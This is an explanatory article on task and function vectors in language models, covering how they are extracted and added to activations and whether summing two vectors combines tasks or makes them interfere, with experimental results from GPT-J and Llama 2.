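# Adding task vectors: when two tasks combine and when they interfere

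## What a task vector is and how it is added to a model

A task vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's activations to make the model perform a particular task. Activations are the numbers the model computes while it processes text. The task can be as simple as translating a word into French or naming a country's capital, and the prompt doesn't have to mention it. To create the vector, researchers run the model on examples of the task and record its activations.

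Two task vectors from the same model have the same number of entries, so you can always add them, but the effect on the model is much harder to predict. The model might perform both tasks (for instance, giving the French translation in capital letters), perform only one, or produce nonsense. The method requires access to a model's internals, so nearly all the evidence comes from open models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

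### The residual stream and the last token

Today's language models are mostly transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It works in layers: 28 in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, and 80 in the largest version of Meta's Llama 2. At each token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. The additions come from attention heads, which bring in information from other positions in the text, and from a small network called a multilayer perceptron, which works on one position at a time. For layer $\ell$:

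$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, $m_\ell$ is the output of that layer's multilayer perceptron, and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of its $j$-th attention head. The model predicts the next token from the residual stream at the last position of the prompt, after the final layer. Most work on task vectors therefore intervenes at that position. A vector that a researcher adds there becomes one more term in the sum that makes up the residual stream.

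Task vectors come from research on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Given "vanish → appear, short → tall, increase →", a capable model continues with "decrease". The prompt contains no instruction to produce opposites, and the model's weights don't change. So by the time the model answers, its activations must hold some information about which task the examples demonstrate.

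### Extracting a vector

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, began with the simplest way to extract that information. They took many prompts for one task, each with several example pairs and a new query word, recorded the residual stream at the last token after a given layer, and averaged the results. The words differ from prompt to prompt, so the average should mostly keep what the prompts share. When they added the average for the antonym task at layer 12 of GPT-J as it processed a word with no examples before it, the model gave the correct antonym 24.3% of the time.

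Their better method looks for the attention heads that carry the task. It starts with the average output of every head over a set $P_t$ of ordinary prompts for task $t$ (100 prompts, with ten examples each):

$$\bar a^t_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

Next they spoiled the prompts by shuffling the answers, so that the examples no longer demonstrated anything. While the model processed a spoiled prompt $\tilde p$, they replaced the output of a single head with its average from the intact prompts, and measured how far the probability of the correct answer $y$ rose. This is the head's causal indirect effect:

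$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p) = f(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a^t_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

The function $f$ stands for the model, and $f(\tilde p)[y]$ for the probability it gives to $y$. Averaging the effect over all tasks and all spoiled prompts gives each head one score. GPT-J has 448 heads, and Todd and colleagues kept the ten with the highest scores. Most of the ten sit in the early and middle layers, and they attend mainly to the answers in the examples. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 the authors kept 100 heads out of 5,120. Calling the chosen set $\mathcal{A}$, they defined the function vector for a task as the sum of the heads' average outputs on it:

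$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a^t_{\ell j}$$

The outputs of heads in different layers can be summed because they all write into the same residual stream. The ranking of heads averages over tasks, so every function vector in GPT-J uses the same ten heads. The antonym and translation vectors therefore differ only in those heads' average outputs.

### Adding it to a bare word

To use the vector, Todd and colleagues added it to the residual stream at the last token, after a layer about a third of the way up (layer 9 in GPT-J, layer 26 in the largest Llama 2), and let the remaining layers run as usual:

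$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + v_t$$

The hardest test prompt is a single word in a question-and-answer format, "Q: word A:", with no examples or instruction. Without help, the models almost never perform the intended task, since the prompt doesn't specify it. An easier test keeps ten examples in the prompt but shuffles their answers. The accuracies below are averages over six tasks: antonyms, capitalising a word, country to capital, English to French, present to past tense, and singular to plural.

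| Model | Bare word | Bare word + vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples + vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These figures count only the words that each model gets right when it sees ten proper examples. So 57.5% is roughly the share of GPT-J's ability on these tasks that the vector brings out, though results were similar on the unfiltered words. The plain layer average reached only 9.5% on bare words in GPT-J, which is a good reason to pick heads. On 34 further tasks, the function vectors reached 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2 70B. They had little effect on a few tasks in GPT-J, including synonyms and sentiment classification.

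The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J normally completes 'The word "daily" means' with "every day", but with the English–French vector added, it wrote "tous les jours".

*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) independently found much the same thing, and Todd and colleagues note on their project page that the two preprints appeared on the same day. Hendel and colleagues used the whole residual stream instead of selecting heads. They gave the model examples followed by a dummy query, such as "Plum", and recorded the residual stream at the final arrow after a middle layer. They then gave the model a prompt with only the real query and replaced the corresponding state with the recorded one. Over 18 tasks, in LLaMA, GPT-J and Pythia models of 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, this kept about 80–90% of the accuracy the models had with examples in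 the prompt; without the vector they reached only 10–20%. Hendel and colleagues took the name "task vector" from earlier work on differences between model weights, and the term is still used for both.

They also tested vectors that conflicted with the prompt. The examples in the prompt showed one task, such as changing present to past tense, while the vector came from another, such as changing present tense to the "-ing" form. The model performed the vector's task in 95% of cases for that pair, and in 77% and 78% for two others. One task displaced the other, as one would expect when the new state overwrites the old one. Adding a vector, as Todd and colleagues did, keeps the existing state, so both tasks could at least be present together.

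### Triggering a task and performing it

Todd and colleagues argue that a function vector triggers a task rather than performing it. The alternative they considered is an older idea from word embeddings, the vectors that represent individual words, where adding a fixed offset can sometimes turn one word into a related one. If a function vector worked this way, it would push the model from "France" towards "Paris" without further computation in the layers above.

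Antonyms show that a task vector can't work simply by being added to a word's vector to give the answer's vector. If a fixed vector $v$ turned every word into its opposite this way, then big + $v$ = small and small + $v$ = big. Adding the two equations gives $2v = 0$, so $v$ would be zero and "big" and "small" would have the same vector. But a single antonym vector does work in both directions inside the model, so the computation after the vector is added must treat the two words differently.

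The vector has almost no effect when added in late layers, which is further evidence that it needs later layers to act on it. In Llama 2 70B, the effect drops after about layer 48 of 80. If the vector carried the answer itself, it should work as well in late layers as in early ones, since the residual stream would pass it on to the output unchanged.

The vector's lack of effect at late layers is hard to explain by weakness alone. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested 12 tasks on six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and found that the vectors worked best at layers 2 to 8, even when multiplied by factors of up to five. However, his vectors are differences between average activations, built without selecting heads, and his prompts name the task ("The opposite of X is"), which makes the setting easier than a bare word.

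The remaining evidence comes from the tokens that vectors decode to. Applying a model's output layer directly to a vector, as if it were the final state, gives a ranking of tokens. The past-tense vector decodes to "received", "changed" and "killed", and the country–capital vector to "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris". The English–French vector decodes to gibberish. To test whether these tokens fully explain a function vector's effect, Todd and colleagues built new vectors that decoded to the same top 100 tokens with the same probabilities, and tried them on bare words. Accuracy on antonyms fell from 48.2% with the original vectors to 4.8% with the new ones, and on capitalisation from 70.5% to 5.7%. Country–capital accuracy fell less, from 83.2% to 58.1%.

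Matching the entire vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens recovered much more for some tasks (39.6% for antonyms, 42.0% against 44.7% for French) but little for past tense. This evidence is therefore the least clear of the three lines, but it does show that the top decoded words are usually not enough to rebuild a working vector. Consistent with this, Nadaf found that vectors that steered with over 90% accuracy still decoded to incoherent tokens. He also found that vectors worked best on tasks where the model already did well without them (correlations of 0.72 to 0.87), as one would expect if they use abilities the model already has rather than add new ones.

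It is less clear how the later layers turn the vector into an answer. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) says it is still "poorly understood" how task vectors emerge, function and encode a task.

### What held up after 2023

The original results are from 2023, on models that were small or mid-sized even then. Later work supports the findings about the heads' role. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) disabled heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters, comparing function-vector heads with induction heads. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, and many researchers had thought they were the main mechanism of in-context learning. Disabling the function-vector heads reduced accuracy more, and the gap widened with model size. In models above 1 billion parameters,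 disabling induction heads reduced accuracy about as much as disabling random heads, provided the top function-vector heads were left intact.

Neither kind of vector works reliably. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested both on 11 tasks and up to 36 models, from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. With Todd and colleagues' default settings, function vectors reached 90% of five-example accuracy in only 20% of model–task combinations. Searching over the number of heads and the strength of the vector raised this to 52%. Vectors in the style of Hendel and colleagues reached the same level of accuracy in 35% of combinations. Some function vectors needed many heads, and in Mistral-v0.3 7B the country–capital vector had no effect until it included 128. Translation out of English was especially difficult and tended to need more heads, which matters here because translation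 is an obvious candidate for combining with other tasks. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports working function vectors in Qwen3 models but none that worked without examples in Gemma 3. A vector that fails on its own is unlikely to work in a sum, so any test of addition has to check each vector separately first.

The recipe is open to dispute. Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, object that a plain sum gives every chosen head the same weight, and they learn the weights by gradient descent instead. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, found that some task-sensitive heads in Pythia models of 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters work against the correct answer. Disabling them raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points on artificial rule-following tasks. One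 group of heads worked against correct answers on such a task but supported them on antonyms. Wang's models are small, and he selects heads differently from Todd and colleagues, but his finding makes it unsafe to assume that a head plays the same role in every task.

The correction most relevant to addition is that a function vector can also encode the format and language of the examples it came from. Todd and colleagues had stressed that their vectors carried over well to new contexts, and across 20 other prompt templates GPT-J still averaged 40.0% on bare words. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, changed the format more drastically. In Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models, they found that function vectors from open-ended prompts were nearly orthogonal to those for the same concept from multiple-choice prompts. They then steered Llama 3.1 70B with antonym vectors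 on prompts that mixed antonyms with French translation. For the word "salty", the vector from English examples raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from French examples promoted the beginnings of French words for "sweet", and the one from multiple-choice examples mostly promoted an opening bracket.

An "antonym vector" may also be a vector for English, or for a style of question, so adding it to a translation vector could introduce a second, unwanted influence on the output language. Todd and colleagues tried some arithmetic on function vectors in 2023, with mixed success. Each vector can trigger one task, at least in the models and tasks where it works. Does a model given the sum of two vectors perform both tasks?

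## What a sum of two tasks could mean, and how to test it

Researchers use "composition" for at least three different outcomes, so whether a model performs "both" tasks depends on which outcome is meant. A plain sum, which adds two task vectors with no further training or correction, suits some of these outcomes better than others.

### Chains, joint constraints and mixtures

In a chain, the model applies one task to the result of the other, so it computes $g(f(x))$. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, wrote 18 composite tasks in this form. One adds 10 and then doubles, turning 699 into 709 and then 1418. Another drops a word's last letter and then reverses the rest, turning "responsible" into "lbisnopser".

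A joint constraint requires one output that satisfies both tasks. For example, "CHAT" is French for "cat" and is in capitals, and a model could produce it without any intermediate result. Satisfying both tasks is easiest when each fixes a different output aspect (a property of the output, such as its language, letter case or meaning).

Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models*, gave this idea a formal definition. They work on image generators, and their example is an oil painting of a particular dog, with the content from one model and the style from another. Let $p_i$ be the distribution of outputs for task $i$ alone, and let $\Pi_i$ be a function that extracts the aspect we want from that task. A combined distribution $\hat p$ succeeds if, for every $i$,

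$$\Pi_i \sharp \hat p = \Pi_i \sharp p_i$$

The symbol $\sharp$ means "the distribution you get after applying the function". For "cat", $\Pi_1$ would keep the word and ignore its case, and $\Pi_2$ would keep the case and ignore the word. The combined outputs should then contain the same words as the French outputs and the same letter case as the capitalised ones. Bradley and colleagues point out that many distributions may meet the definition, or none. No distribution meets it if one task requires French and the other German.

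Some composite tasks fit both descriptions. Khandelwal and Pavlick's chain from "bogus" to "authentic" to the Spanish "auténtico" also gives a word that has the opposite meaning and is in Spanish. But there is no obvious way to split 1418 into a part from adding 10 and a part from doubling.

In a mixture, the model sometimes gives one task's answer and sometimes the other's. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, describe it as a weighted sum over tasks $t$:

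$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) \approx \sum_t P(\text{output} \mid t, \text{prompt})\, P(t \mid \text{prompt})$$

In experiments with Llama 3 8B, researchers mixed tasks by extracting two task vectors in the style of Hendel and colleagues and inserting a weighted average, $\lambda v_1 + (1-\lambda) v_2$. When the two tasks were to copy the first or the second item from a pair, changing $\lambda$ moved probability from one item to the other. When the tasks were to translate numbers into German or Italian, the two correct answers were usually the model's top two, although irrelevant outputs together took a large share of the probability. They also note that after the first token a model tends to settle on a single task, so a reader would see only one answer.

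At $\lambda = 1/2$, the average is half the plain sum and points in the same direction, so adding two vectors does not guarantee a joint result rather than a mixture.

### Why a plain sum has no order

Chains raise a problem that no choice of model can fix. Addition gives the same result in either order:

$$v_f + v_g = v_g + v_f$$

Suppose $f$ capitalises a word's first letter and $g$ reverses the word. Starting from "cat", capitalising and then reversing gives "taC", while reversing and then capitalising gives "Tac". If a researcher adds both vectors at the same layer and position, the model's activations and output probabilities are the same whichever order the researcher intended. Its answer can be correct for at most one of the two orders. The model may well produce the answer for one order by default, so an experiment that scores only that order could look like a success.

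*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024), a survey of how networks might represent structure, points out that a sum of vectors represents an unordered set. Adding a "duck" vector to a "capybara" vector can describe a scene with both animals, but the sum is the same whether the duck sits on the capybara or the capybara sits on the duck.

Translation and uppercasing escape the problem because the order doesn't matter. "Cat" becomes "CHAT" whichever task comes first, as long as the translation keeps the capitals. A plain sum could therefore work for this pair, but it might not. Xu, Shi and Liang (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Have Compositional Ability?*, used prompts instead of vectors to test a similar pair of tasks, capitalising two words and swapping them, which also give the same answer in either order. Together they turn "bell ford" into "FORD BELL".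 Llama 2 70B scored 100% on each task alone, but only 37% on the combination when its prompt contained examples of the separate tasks and none of the two together.

The same model scored 97% when the tasks applied to different parts of the input, as in turning "684 cat" into "685 CAT" by adding one to the number and putting the word in capitals. This suggests that sums can work when the input shows which task belongs to which part, since a plain sum doesn't include that information. For example, the sum for capitalising the first word and reversing the second is the same as the sum for reversing the first and capitalising the second.

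Adding the vectors at different layers breaks the symmetry. Suppose the researcher adds $v_f$ at one layer and $v_g$ at a later one, and let $F$ stand for the layers in between. With $h$ as the residual stream at the earlier layer, the state after both additions is $F(h + v_f) + v_g$. For small vectors, this is approximately

$$F(h) + J v_f + v_g$$

where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $F$ at $h$. Exchanging the two vectors gives $F(h) + J v_g + v_f$, and the two states differ by $(J - I)(v_f - v_g)$, with $I$ the identity matrix. The model can therefore distinguish the two arrangements to the extent that the layers in between transform the vectors. Wattenberg and Viégas describe the same remedy in general form: an ordered pair $(x, y)$ can be represented as $Ax + By$, with two different matrices.

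But a distinguishable state is not enough, because the later layers must also treat the vector added first as the task to perform first. The derivation doesn't show that they do. The choice of layers is also limited, since function vectors lose their effect in late layers.

Researchers sometimes use different layers for a more practical reason. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) deals with steering vectors, which change an attribute of the whole response, such as its tone. It picks the better of layers 16 and 20 for each vector separately. When two vectors share a layer, one of its methods first removes from the second vector whatever points along the first:

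$$v_2^{\perp} = v_2 - (v_2 \cdot \hat v_1)\, \hat v_1$$

Here $\hat v_1$ is $v_1$ scaled to length one. The correction only subtracts a multiple of $v_1$, so the corrected sum is the same two vectors with different weights. It encodes which vector comes first only through those weights.

### Three ways to test a sum

The most direct test is task accuracy, meaning how often the model gives the whole composite answer. Suppose the composite task is to translate a word into French and write it in capitals, so "cat" should become "CHAT". A model might answer half the test words in lowercase French ("chat") and the other half in English capitals ("CAT"). Scoring the two tasks separately would give 50% on each, which looks like partial success at both, but the model never gives a correct composite answer.

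*Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu et al., 2025) avoids this by comparing each output with the composite answer and both single-task answers. One of its tasks is to replace two words with their opposites and swap them, so "Rich Humble" should become "Proud Poor". "Poor Proud" means the model only found the opposites, and "Humble Rich" means it only swapped the words. The paper used prompts, not vectors, but the same scoring works for vectors. In its experiments on 12 open models, the models often made errors by doing only one of the two tasks, and adding examples of one task to the prompt made them more likely to do only that one.

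The second test looks at activations. It asks whether the state a model reaches when a prompt requests both tasks is the sum of the two separate effects. Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, uses four prompts for this, combining a persona $X$ with a task $Y$. One prompt has a neutral persona and a neutral task, one changes only the persona (to Yoda, say), one changes only the task (to writing a haiku about Monday mornings), and one changes both. Writing $B$ for a neutral baseline and $h$ for the residual stream at a chosen layer and position, the effects are

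$$D_X = h_{XB} - h_{BB}, \qquad D_Y = h_{BY} - h_{BB}, \qquad D_{XY} = h_{XY} - h_{BB}$$

and the interaction term is

$$D_{XY} - D_X - D_Y = h_{XY} - h_{XB} - h_{BY} + h_{BB}$$

The baseline prompt matters because all four states share a lot that is unrelated to either instruction, such as the format of the prompt, and adding $h_{XB}$ to $h_{BY}$ would count it twice. If the interaction term is zero, the two effects add exactly. Xu judges the size of the interaction term by dividing its length by the length of $D_{XY}$. He also replaces the state $h_{XY}$ with the sum $h_{BB} + D_X + D_Y$ and measures how much the model's predictions for the next ten tokens change.

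The third test looks at output probabilities. Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, use it for weight task vectors, which are differences between the weights of a fine-tuned model and its base model. It needs only the model's outputs, so it works for activations as well. Let $p_0$ be the probabilities without any vector, and $p_a$ and $p_b$ the probabilities with each vector alone. If the two effects are additive in the logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities, then for each token $w$

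$$p_{\text{add}}(w) \propto \frac{p_a(w)\, p_b(w)}{p_0(w)}$$

The same formula follows if the tasks are conditions $a$ and $b$ on an output $x$ and, once $x is known, learning whether it meets one condition doesn't help predict whether it meets the other, so $P(a, b \mid x) = P(a \mid x) P(b \mid x)$. Bayes' rule then gives $p(x \mid a, b) \propto p(x \mid a)\, p(x \mid b) / p(x)$. *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models* (2022) derives the rule this way for images. *Controllable Image Generation with Composed Parallel Token Prediction* (2026) applies it to outputs drawn from a fixed list, as a language model's tokens are, and compares it to intersecting two sets.

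An invented example shows how this differs from a mixture. Suppose a model can answer "cat" in only four ways:

| Output | No vector | French vector | Capitals vector | Additive prediction | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 81% | 9% | 9% | 1% | 9% |
| CAT | 9% | 1% | 81% | 9% | 41% |
| chat | 9% | 81% | 1% | 9% | 41% |
| CHAT | 1% | 9% | 9% | 81% | 9% |

Each vector alone makes "CHAT" nine times more likely than before, though still unlikely, and the additive prediction multiplies the two increases. The prediction must divide by $p_0$ because otherwise the model's initial preference for lower-case English would count twice, and all four outputs would come out at 25%.

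The formula suits joint constraints, but it is a poor standard for chains. Adding 10 to 699 and then doubling the result gives 1418, which is the wrong answer for either task alone, so there is no reason to expect either vector alone to make it more likely. Bradley and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the product is zero wherever either factor is zero. If one image model only draws an object at the lower left and another only draws one at the upper right, the formula can't give a picture with both. When Bradley and colleagues combined image models this way, the result typically lacked some of the objects and sometimes had none. Language models rarely give a token a probability of exactly zero, but a prediction built from very small probabilities is still fragile.

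### Why the tests can disagree

A vector that has no effect passes both additivity tests. If neither vector changes the output, then $p_a = p_b = p_0$, the additive prediction is also $p_0$, and the model matches it exactly while performing neither task. Zhu and colleagues found something similar with weights, where a random direction combined almost perfectly additively with vectors for coding. Likewise, the interaction term can be small just because one instruction barely changes the activations.

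The interaction term also measures something other than whether a sum works. It describes the state the model reaches when the prompt asks for both tasks, and the model can still answer that prompt wrongly. Xu also found that the interaction term could be large even where replacing the state with the sum hardly changed the output. This may be because the next layer rescales its input and so removes part of the difference, but he didn't test this.

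Additive activations don't guarantee additive outputs either. They nearly do at the end of the model, where the logits are a fixed matrix times the final state, so if the final states add, the logits add too, apart from a last rescaling step. But if the activations add at an earlier layer, the remaining attention heads and multilayer perceptrons can produce an output quite different from the sum of the two separate outputs.

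Finally, accuracy depends only on which answer is most probable. In the example above, a model that gave "CHAT" a probability of 45% instead of the predicted 81% would fail the additivity test but still answer correctly, as long as no other output was more probable. When two tasks conflict, a model could match the additive prediction exactly and still produce nothing useful, because the prediction doesn't take into account which answer is correct.

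### Controls

Showing that two vectors combine or interfere requires several comparisons. Interference here means that adding one task's vector removes the other task's effect or makes the output incoherent.

The prompted baseline gives the model the composite task in words or examples, with no vectors. Without it, a researcher could blame addition for the model's failure on a task it can't do at all. Khandelwal and Pavlick found that even when Llama 3 3B solved every step of a chain correctly, it still failed the whole chain in 20–100% of cases, depending on the task. The lower limit is how often the model answers correctly when given the same words without any vector or instruction.

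A prompted model has the whole instruction available at every layer, whereas an added vector acts at one position. The direct vector, extracted from examples of the composite task, is a fairer comparison. If it fails too, the problem is using a single vector for this task, not the addition. Xu, Shi and Liang saw both outcomes in their experiments with prompts. Examples of the composite task raised Llama 2 70B from 37% to 100% on capitalising and swapping, so the model had the ability but the separate examples hadn't brought it out. On a pair of arithmetic tasks, composite examples left it at 12%.

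Testing each vector alone, on the same words and at the same layer and strength, catches two errors. One is blaming interference when the sum fails because one vector was already weak. The other is crediting the sum with something that one vector does by itself. Function vectors can carry the format and language of their examples, so a French vector built from examples in capitals might produce "CHAT" without an uppercase vector added to it.

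Lengths need matching because a sum is usually longer than its parts:

$$\|v_f + v_g\|^2 = \|v_f\|^2 + \|v_g\|^2 + 2\, v_f \cdot v_g$$

Two vectors of equal length at right angles give a sum about 1.41 times as long as either, and two that point the same way give a sum twice as long. Incoherent output may therefore come from the length of the sum, whatever the tasks. If one vector is much longer than the other, it may also dominate just because it is longer. Researchers can rescale both vectors to the same length, and then rescale the sum to a length at which single vectors work. Rescaling the sum weakens each task's contribution, so it is best to report results with and without this step. A short weight vector may also seem more additive just because it keeps the model close to the base model, so Zhu and colleagues rescale their weight vectors to a common length.

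The last control is a random sum, which replaces one task vector with a random vector of the same length. If the French vector loses its effect as often when added to a random vector as when added to the capitals vector, the loss has nothing to do with capitals. This is a weak test, though, because a random vector in a space with thousands of dimensions is almost at right angles to any given task vector. Using the vector for an unrelated third task is a stricter test, because it shows whether the damage comes from this particular pair or from adding any second task.

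## Combining "which word" with "what to do to it"

Todd and colleagues tried function vector arithmetic on composite tasks that involve choosing a word from a list and then changing it. In the Last-Capital task, for example, the correct answer for "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France" is "Paris", the capital of the last country. They built a vector for this task from the vectors of three simpler tasks, without using any examples of Last-Capital.

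| Task | What the model should do | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| First-Copy | Repeat the first country | Italy |
| First-Capital | Name the first country's capital | Rome |
| Last-Copy | Repeat the last country | France |
| Last-Capital | Name the last country's capital | Paris |

The formula is

$$v^*_{\text{Last-Capital}} = v_{\text{Last-Copy}} + v_{\text{First-Capital}} - v_{\text{First-Copy}}$$

The star distinguishes the composed vector from the direct vector, which comes from examples of Last-Capital. The formula works like the analogy "Last-Copy is to Last-Capital as First-Copy is to First-Capital." If the analogy holds exactly, the four vectors are the corners of a parallelogram.

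### Why the formula subtracts First-Copy

Suppose that each function vector is the sum of a selection part $s$, a transformation part $t$ and a component $c$ that all the list tasks share. The shared component could include the question-and-answer format, for example. Function vectors probably do contain something like $c$, because nothing in their recipe removes what the tasks have in common. The three ingredients are then

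$$v_{\text{First-Copy}} = c + s_{\text{first}} + t_{\text{copy}}$$
$$v_{\text{First-Capital}} = c + s_{\text{first}} + t_{\text{capital}}$$
$$v_{\text{Last-Copy}} = c + s_{\text{last}} + t_{\text{copy}}$$

A plain sum of First-Capital and Last-Copy gives

$$2c + s_{\text{first}} + s_{\text{last}} + t_{\text{copy}} + t_{\text{capital}}$$

This counts the shared component twice and contains both selections and both transformations. Subtracting First-Copy leaves only what the composite task needs:

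$$v^*_{\text{Last-Capital}} = c + s_{\text{last}} + t_{\text{capital}}$$

The coefficients in the formula (1, 1 and −1) add up to one, so anything all three vectors share appears exactly once. Averaging First-Capital and Last-Copy would also include $c$ once, but it would halve the two parts we want and keep half of each part we don't.

Real vectors may not split so neatly. The difference between the direct vector and the composed one is

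$$v_{\text{Last-Capital}} - v_{\text{First-Capital}} - v_{\text{Last-Copy}} + v_{\text{First-Copy}}$$

which is the interaction term, with First-Copy as the baseline. If it is zero, the composed vector is identical to the direct vector, so the two must have the same accuracy. Any clear difference in accuracy is therefore evidence that the parallelogram isn't exact.

### Results in GPT-J

Todd and colleagues repeated the construction for eight transformations, always with the last word of the list. They added each vector at the usual layer and position, to a prompt with a list but no examples. They counted an answer as correct if the model's most probable next token matched the first token of the right answer. Unlike in their main experiments, they kept the items that GPT-J gets wrong even with ten examples.

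| Change to the last word | Ten examples, no vector | Direct vector | Composed vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% |
| Capitalise | 91% | 64% | 76% |
| Country to capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| English to French | 45% | 16% | 6% |
| Present to past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Singular to plural | 90% | 28% | 29% |
| Capitalise first letter | 75% | 76% | 95% |
| Product to company | 35% | 30% | 41% |

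(The paper describes the two capitalisation tasks in almost the same words. The first-letter vector decodes to tokens such as "CN" and "DR", which suggests that its task is to give only the letter.)

The composed vector beat the direct vector on seven of the eight tasks, although its one-point lead on plurals is within the error. This is less impressive than it sounds because the direct vector scored 30% or less on six tasks. On average, the composed vector reached 43%, the direct vector 31% and prompting 60%. The composed vector beat prompting on only three tasks (capital cities, first letters and companies). On their project page, Todd and colleagues write that the vectors compose "well on many tasks". The paper's phrase "to some extent" seems closer to these results, since the composed vector got more than half the answers right on just three tasks.

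Neither Last-Copy nor First-Capital alone could explain the capital-city result, since Last-Copy should give "France" and First-Capital should give "Rome". The model must have used information from both. But the published tables don't include the plain sum, so we can't tell from them how much the subtraction helped.

The same result is also the strongest evidence against an exact parallelogram. If the interaction term were zero, the direct vector would have scored 60% too, rather than 15%. GPT-J names the last country's capital only 32% of the time with ten examples, so its activations on those prompts may represent the task poorly. That could explain why the composed vector, which doesn't use those prompts, does better, provided that GPT-J handles the three simpler tasks well. The paper doesn't test this explanation, and it describes averaging only over prompts that the model answers correctly,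 which should reduce the problem.

### Results in Llama 2

The authors repeated the experiment in two sizes of Llama 2, with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters.

| Change to the last word | 13B: ten examples | 13B: direct | 13B: composed | 70B: ten examples | 70B: direct | 70B: composed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 53% | 26% | 17% | 67% | 43% | 47% |
| Capitalise | 94% | 63% | 70% | 99% | 93% | 95% |
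| Country to capital | 86% | 73% | 37% | 81% | 91% | 94% |
| English to French | 75% | 32% | 12% | 84% | 13% | 17% |
| Present to past tense | 96% | 22% | 24% | 98% | 93% | 94% |
| Singular to plural | 89% | 43% | 53% | 98% | 69% | 69% |
| Capitalise first letter | 85% | 89% | 89% | 67% | 60% | 68% |
| Product to company | 47% | 44% | 60% | 49% | 34% | 34% |

The composed vector's advantage disappears in the 13B model. It scored higher than the direct vector on four tasks, the same on one and lower on three. On capital cities, it scored half as much as the direct vector. GPT-J's large gain on that task may therefore be due more to its weak direct vector than to any general benefit of composing.

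The average absolute difference in accuracy between the two vectors was about 14 percentage points in GPT-J, 12.5 in Llama 2 13B and under 3 in Llama 2 70B. We would expect a small difference in the 70B model if the parallelogram were nearly exact there, but this doesn't prove that it is, because two different vectors can have the same accuracy. With only three models, the trend also might not come from size.

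The 70B results also show that a vector can beat ten examples without any composition. On capital cities the direct vector scored 91%, against 81% for prompting.

### Are choosing and changing a word separate?

Todd and colleagues suggest that composition may have worked because choosing a word and transforming it are different components of a task. Function vectors might trigger complementary mechanisms, one that locates and extracts the input and another that transforms it. In the algebra above, the selection part and the transformation part would then affect different computations, so adding one wouldn't disturb the other.

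The experiment can't establish this, because each of its composite tasks pairs a selection with a transformation. A comparison needs pairs that overlap more, such as the two transformations (antonyms and translation) summed in *Task-driven Layerwise Additive Activation Intervention* (2025). But the failures provide a partial test. If the two parts are separate, a transformation vector that works on a single word should work about as well on a word chosen from a list.

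For six of the tasks, the paper also gives GPT-J's accuracy when the transformation's own vector is added to a single word:

| Transformation | Single word, own vector | Last word of a list, composed vector |
|---|---|---|
| Capitalise | 71% | 76% |
| Country to capital | 83% | 60% |
| Singular to plural | 47% | 29% |
| Present to past tense | 20% | 29% |
| English to French | 45% | 6% |
| Antonym | 48% | 7% |

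The single-word figures exclude words that GPT-J gets wrong when given examples, so the columns are only roughly comparable. Comparing them still distinguishes two kinds of failure that look alike in the main results.

The composed vector does poorly on past tense in GPT-J because the past-tense vector is itself weak. GPT-J gets 89% with examples and only 29% with the composed vector, but the past-tense vector manages only 20% even on single words. Part of this weakness comes from adding all the heads' outputs at one layer. Adding each output at its own layer instead improved past tense on single words. The problem disappears in Llama 2 70B, where the composed past-tense vector reaches 94%.

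Scores drop more for plurals when GPT-J has to select the word first. But in all three models, the composed vector does at least as well on plurals as the direct vector, so composing the vectors doesn't seem to cause the drop. The scoring may overstate how well both vectors do on plurals, because a model that just repeats the singular word gets credit when that whole word is the plural's first token.

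Translation and antonyms fit the hypothesis worst. Their vectors work on nearly half of single words in GPT-J but almost never on the last word of a list. For French, the direct vector also did better than the composed one in both GPT-J and Llama 2 13B, so composing lost something that a single vector could carry. In Llama 2 70B, though, the direct vector fails as well (13%, against 84% with prompting), and according to the paper, the French vector was already weak on single words in that model.

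### Evidence from attention heads

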